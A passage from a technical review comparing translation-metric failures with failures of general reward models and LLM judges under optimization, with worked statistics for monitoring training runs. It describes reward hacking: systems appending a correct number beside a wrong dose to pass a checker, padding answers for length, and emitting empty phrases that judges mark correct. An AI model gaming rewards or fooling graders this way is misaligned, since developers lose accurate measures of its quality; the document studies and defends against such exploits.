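where $\overline{\Delta F}$ is the average difference between the systems in metric score, $\overline{\Delta H}$ is the average difference in human rating, and $\lambda$ sets how much the metric counts. The part in brackets uses the rated sample to remove the metric's bias.

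Suppose a developer compares a system before and after training. The metric shows an average gain of 4.0 points on 1,000 unrated sentences and 4.2 points on 100 rated ones, where human ratings fell by 1.0. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate is

$$0.5\times 4.0+(-1.0-0.5\times 4.2)=-1.1.$$

The metric's large gain has almost no effect on the result, because the rated sample shows that the gain isn't real. The metric adds precision if its differences track human differences from sentence to sentence, because it then helps correct for a rated sample that happens to contain unusually easy or difficult sentences. With many unrated sentences and the best choice of $\lambda$, the method reduces the number of human ratings needed by a share roughly equal to the squared correlation between the two differences. That share is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and 9% for one of 0.3. In the example, a correlation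 of 0.5 would give the 100 ratings the precision of almost 130.

Gao and colleagues tested this on WMT data from 2022 to 2024 by repeatedly sampling 20 to 200 rated sentences, with 800 unrated ones. When they used only the language-model metric GEMBA, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

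When there were few ratings, the standard significance test could show differences too often. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, was more reliable but less sensitive. People should also rate both systems on the same sources, because using different sources increased the variance by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

A system in training needs new ratings, because training may have changed how far the metric misjudges it. The method is also poor at detecting rare errors, because it estimates average quality. If 1% of translations contain a wrong dose, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none, and even one or two would barely change the average.

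### Monitoring a training run

Running a detector on translations of the same source sentences at every checkpoint makes rare errors easier to track. For example, every 500 training steps a developer could translate the same 2,000 sentences that contain numbers, then record the reward and how many translations the detector flags.

| Step | Average reward | Flagged | Newly flagged since step 0 | No longer flagged |
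|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.780 | 80 | – | – |
| 500 | 0.801 | 84 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.812 | 96 | 22 | 6 |
| 1,500 | 0.818 | 130 | 58 | 8 |

Suppose 60 of the 80 translations flagged at the start are false alarms, so the real error rate is 1%. By step 1,000, the flagged share has risen from 4.0% to only 4.8%. If the developer treated the two checkpoints as independent samples, the increase of 16 flagged translations would be about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

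But the sources are the same, so most of the false alarms recur and cancel out. Only the sentences whose status changed matter. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the difference between newly flagged ($b$) and no longer flagged ($c$) would have a standard error of $\sqrt{b+c}$. At step 1,000 this gives

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{22-6}{\sqrt{28}}\approx 3.0.$$

This is strong evidence of a real change, though a developer who checks dozens of checkpoints should require a higher $z$. At step 500, $z$ was only 1.1. The reward rose throughout, so it could not have served as a warning.

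The next step is to read the 22 newly flagged translations, which takes a few minutes. They may be correct. If training has made the system's style freer, for example, it may write "a dozen" for "12", and the detector will flag it. If most of the 22 are real errors, the error rate has nearly doubled, and the developer can stop training, return to step 500 or change the reward.

Checking the samples drawn during training could also reveal a rare exploit before it appears in the test translations, because the samples are far more numerous and include outputs that the system doesn't yet produce by default. Sorting the samples by reward and reading those at the top is a simple way to look for exploits that no detector covers.

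### When the detector becomes part of the reward

A working detector can also be added to the reward or used to choose training examples. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) does the latter. BLASER 2.0-QE scores a large number of the system's translations, and those beyond a threshold become examples of what to avoid. But the system can learn only from the hallucinations that BLASER detects, and on *HalOmi*, BLASER misordered about one pair in nine for high-resource languages and one in five for low-resource ones.

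Suppose a system makes an error in 2% of translations and the detector catches 80% of these errors. A heavy penalty could eliminate the errors that the detector catches, reducing the error rate to 0.4%, but the detector would then report no errors. If the metric in the reward gives higher scores to translations with these remaining errors, they can become more common without the detector flagging them.

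The system may also learn to satisfy the detector without fixing the error. The number check in *SALTED* only requires the right number to appear somewhere, so a system could keep a wrong dose and add the correct figure at the end of the sentence. The word-alignment reward described earlier led to a similar exploit, in which the system copied source words. An entailment model's output barely changes when words are jumbled, so using one as the only reward would do little to keep translations readable.

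Raunak and colleagues used a more cautious method. They took training sentences that had passed the unit check and replaced the units in both languages, for example changing "43 mm" to "43 feet" in English and "43 Fuß" in German. Fine-tuning on 20,000 such pairs, mixed with ordinary data, reduced flagged unit errors from 19 to 2 in 100,000 translations, and BLEU stayed at 31.4. Because the system imitated correct examples instead of searching for outputs that passed the check, it had little opportunity to exploit the detector. In the remaining errors, it dropped the unit along with a whole clause, which unit substitutions can't correct.

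Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one detector out of the reward, preferably one that works differently from those in it. If the reward includes word alignment, for example, an entailment model or a human reader can check whether the translation preserves the meaning. Using the held-out detector to choose a checkpoint also optimizes against it to some extent, but picking one of ten checkpoints is far weaker optimization than thousands of training updates.

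## Whether the same failures appear in reward models for general language models

Most reward models are built for tasks other than translation. Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to score highly on that model. Researchers have tested these reward models with planted errors and harmless edits, similar to the tests of translation metrics, and have measured what happens when a system optimizes for their scores.

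### Two fields that rarely cite each other

Gehrmann argues that research on metrics and research on reward models are so separate that they repeat each other's mistakes. The evidence includes a citation analysis of up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, which assigned cited papers to a field by words such as "metric" or "reward" in the title or abstract. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields, while almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers were to other reward model papers. Sorting papers by keyword is crude, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

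Two small experiments suggest what is lost through the separation. The first used the hard translation items from a reward model benchmark whose original evaluation included no translation metrics. The task is to pick which of two translations people rated higher, and the figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Model | German–English | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
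| GPT-4o | 71 | 77 | 61 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 76 | 69 | 79 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 59 | 59 | 68 | 86 |

CometKiwi was three years old and far smaller than Aya Expanse. It had clearly the best result on English–Chinese and came within a point of the best on English–German, but did much worse on translations into English. In the reranking study, CometKiwi also scored fluent Chinese above broken Icelandic, so a good result on such pairs is weak evidence that a metric is safe to optimize.

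In the second experiment, models decided whether an article supported a summary of it. A metric trained on human ratings from the same collection correlated with the raters at 0.59, and prompted language models at between 0.42 and 0.50. Gehrmann cautions that quirks in the annotations may explain some of the gap. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of the summaries, whereas human raters agreed on 73%. Averaging two such judges may therefore remove few of their errors.

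Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods but not models, because a metric used as a reward is no longer a good check on the result (Goodhart's law).

### Small factual errors

A one-word error may barely lower a general reward model's score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with the incorrect "entanglement" lowered the score to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer, with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66, so the clause raised the score nearly twenty times as much as the error lowered it.

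Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models on 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three models ordered correctly.

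| Reward model | Correct answer longer or more formatted | Same style | Wrong answer longer or more formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The results resemble those from the difficulty levels in *ACES*. The first two models usually penalize an error when the answers have the same style, but a more elaborate style can outweigh the penalty. For Skywork, the figures in the last column fall to 28.4% for mathematics and 30.7% for code, so a wrong solution with richer formatting usually scores higher than a correct one. SOLAR has the opposite preference and does best when the correct answer is plainer.

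Newer reward models do better on factual errors. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model passes a factuality item only if it scores one accurate answer above three inaccurate ones, some written by models told to make subtle mistakes. Random scores would pass 25% of the items. The Skywork model in the table passed 69.9%, its successor 84.6%, and the best model 87.2%. However, the answers aren't matched for style, and two language models labeled them, so the labels miss any error that both overlooked.

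The same benchmark has 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of a model's score depends on whether its ratings differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. COMET failed a similar comparison because wording affected its score more than wrong numbers did. Leading reward models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on these questions, but a wrong colour is presumably much easier to notice than a wrong digit in a long sentence.

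### Edits that shouldn't matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to the items of RewardBench, the widely used predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. The changes include putting quotation marks around the text, adding typos, paraphrasing it, and translating it into Spanish and back. None should affect which answer is better, but accuracy fell for all types of reward model, in many cases to below chance. The most accurate of seven conventional reward models lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

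One of the changes exposed a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct solution to its mathematics problems gives the final result in a box, and every wrong one gives it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the reward models' accuracy dropped from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy had come from recognizing the format.

Unlike the adversarial attacks on translation metrics, the changes in *reWordBench* don't target any particular model, so they are better evidence of how reward models normally behave.

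To reduce the problem, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings $s$ and added a penalty for scoring an answer $y$ differently from its paraphrase $\tilde y$:

$$\left(R(x,y)-s\right)^2+\alpha\left(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\right)^2.$$

For ordinary chat, this cut the average loss of accuracy from 15.3 points to 7.9, and for reasoning tasks from 20.7 to 15.8. The model was trained only on paraphrases, but it was also more robust to typos, quotation marks and other changes. It also worked better as a reward when it and a conventionally trained model were each used to select the best of 64 answers, with a language-model judge preferring the new model's selections more often.

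The extra penalty may make the new model less sensitive to one-word factual errors, because it discourages reactions to small changes in wording. *reWordBench* can't test this, because its changes aren't supposed to alter the meaning. On the unaltered benchmark, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.5% for chat and from 84.6% to 78.9% for safety.

### Length and confidence

The best-documented failure under optimization is a preference for long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded that RLHF relies "to a surprising extent" on making answers longer. The problem persists with newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Training with a reward rescaled according to length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from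 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the extra text was therefore unnecessary for the improvement, like the padding that QE rewards encouraged in translations.

The strength of the effect depends on the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward by lengthening the output, while output length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

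Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a wordy correct answer (477). An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones penalized them, and so chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy than when it was concise.

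All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it expressed doubt. When the doubt was added to the correct answer instead, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The nearest equivalent in translation is the bias of some metrics toward fluent but inaccurate text.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal vectors for wordy answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length one. Subtracting the part of each vector $h$ that lies along this direction,

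$$h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p,$$

reduced the length bias without significantly lowering general accuracy. The same method worked for expressions of doubt. It didn't work well for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) or for preferences for the writing style of particular language models, which don't seem to correspond to a single direction.

### A length penalty with a side effect

Correcting one bias can bring out another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

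$$R(x,y)-\lambda\cdot\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

The experiment compared penalties of $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the system also became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both the overconfidence and the drop in trivia accuracy.

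The reward model in this experiment was one of the five that Fein and colleagues had found to favour confident wording. Ordinary training hadn't exploited that preference, which became a problem only when the length penalty reduced the reward for longer answers. The penalty may also have contributed more directly, since admitting doubt takes extra words and the penalty rewards leaving them out.

Something similar happened in translation with the WALAR reward, where word alignment stopped the padding but led systems to copy source words. In both cases, the new problem could be seen only in the optimized system's output.

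Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts optimization pressure to another bias, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. This is because two reward models can agree on the whole test set and still differ on answers that only the optimized system would write. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend testing a correction on at least two systems after best-of-$n$ selection or training, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

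### Fixed answers that judges accept

Universal translations, such as the hotel review that BLEURT rewarded, closely resemble a failure found in language models that grade answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this failure when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and produced only short phrases that would normally introduce a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these phrases as correct, although it had the right answer for comparison.

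Zhao and colleagues then tested ten fixed responses without content, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. On one set covering many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%, though on another set o1 accepted one of the responses 11% of the time. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones, and asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. The tests don't cover judges from 2026.

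At an acceptance rate of 51%, a system that solves 40% of its training problems would get more reward on average by answering with the empty phrase than by attempting the problems. At 5%, the phrase would get much less reward on average, but training could still reinforce it on the hardest problems. If seven of eight attempts at a problem are genuine but wrong and the judge accepts an empty phrase as the eighth, GRPO reinforces that phrase as strongly as it would a real solution.

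Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 20,000 training examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. They kept the ten test responses out of this data. On the many-subject set, the two retrained judges accepted the empty responses at most 0.2% of the time, but on another set the larger judge still accepted some of them about 5% of the time. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders, so it hadn't simply learned to reject more answers.

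BLEURT and these judges failed in similar ways. Each had a correct text for comparison but still gave high scores to an unrelated output, and each of these outputs appeared in a training run before any test revealed it.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of optimization?

Reward models' benchmark scores mostly predict how well they perform in best-of-$n$ selection. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per question from the same language model, then measured the quality of the chosen answers on seven tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average quality was 0.87, and the benchmark's factuality items were the most predictive.

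Benchmark accuracy is a much poorer guide to the results of reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the measure of true quality. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used judges that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers.

| Source | Measure of the reward model | Optimization | Correlation with the result |
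|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Score on *RewardBench 2* | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Liu and colleagues | Score on *RM-Bench* | Reinforcement learning | 0.55 |
| Liu and colleagues | Score on RewardBench | Reinforcement learning | 0.21 |
| Shang and colleagues | Accuracy on pairs from the training data | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
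| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy with sound reasons | Reinforcement learning | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The two correlations from Liu and colleagues rest on only four reward models, and neither is statistically significant. But the overall contrast between selection and training is large. A plausible explanation is that answers selected from 16 samples are like those in the benchmark, while training can move the system towards answers that no benchmark contains.

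Malik and colleagues also trained systems against 17 of their reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 produced almost equally good systems. Some of the highest-scoring ones produced poor systems because they were built from a different language model than the one being trained. A developer who picks the top reward model on the leaderboard may therefore get a worse system than one who trains a lower-scoring reward model from the same base as the system.

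Lai and colleagues show that judges with similar accuracy can produce very different results when used for training. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily with both, but the system trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B deteriorated sharply.

On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In a hypothetical example, someone who froze during a presentation asks for help. One reply is better because it is sympathetic, but the judge chooses it for its bulleted list. A benchmark would count that choice as correct, but a model trained with the same judge would be rewarded for writing lists.

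Checking a judge's reasons was an almost perfect predictor of training results, but the comparison included only a handful of judges, and Lai and colleagues had trained several of them to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons for the benchmarks and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. The method also doesn't work directly on a conventional reward model or COMET, because they give a score without reasons.

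A more general explanation, from Shang and colleagues, is that accuracy counts every misranking equally although many do no harm. If a bad answer beats a good one but scores below the system's current average, training usually won't reinforce it. They therefore propose counting a misranking only when the bad answer scores above that average. This measure usually predicted results better than accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

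Some reward model errors can help training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the system starts out far more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. If it is trained on these true values, the system first comes to favor the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the system moves directly to the best one.

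Shang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified type of policy, that wrong scores hardly matter if they affect only outputs that are improbable at the start of training. This guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. BLEURT's collapse took thousands of steps, which may explain how the hotel review emerged even though it was surely improbable before training.

### Where the comparison with translation breaks down

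Small factual errors are usually harder to detect outside translation, both for the reward model and for anyone monitoring the training. In translation, a program can check whether "15 mg" in the source text is still "15 mg" in the output. An answer to an open question about quantum mechanics has no source text to compare against, so a checker needs outside knowledge to notice that "entanglement" is wrong. Tasks such as mathematics and programming are exceptions, because developers can often compare the result with a known answer or run the code, and may not need a learned reward model at all.

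Good essays also differ from each other much more than correct translations of the same sentence do, so style can more easily outweigh an error in a general reward model. Universal outputs are harder to recognize too, because one response can be correct for many prompts, while one German sentence can't translate a thousand different sources. A polite refusal is the right answer to 284 of the 441 safety prompts in *RM-Bench*, and the swapped-source test for translations would flag it even when it is correct.

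General reward models also cover many more tasks, and their quality varies by task. The leading model on *RewardBench 2* passed 98% of the items on staying on topic but only 66% of those on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. Gehrmann adds that a company's reward model reflects that company's policies, such as which requests to refuse. The same behaviour may therefore be a failure in one reward model and intended in another, whereas a wrong year is an error in any translation.

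The training data differ as well. COMET learned from absolute ratings, while most general reward models learn from comparisons. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}}.$$

Training uses only the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers, and the data don't show why one answer was preferred. If the more accurate answer is usually longer, the reward model can fit the data by rewarding length. Translation researchers, by contrast, have years of MQM annotations that show where the errors are.

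That should make a translation metric harder to mislead, but by less than it seems, because a metric like COMET gets each set of annotations as a single number and so doesn't learn which words were wrong either. The COMET model trained on MQM ratings also did worst on numbers in MBR decoding.
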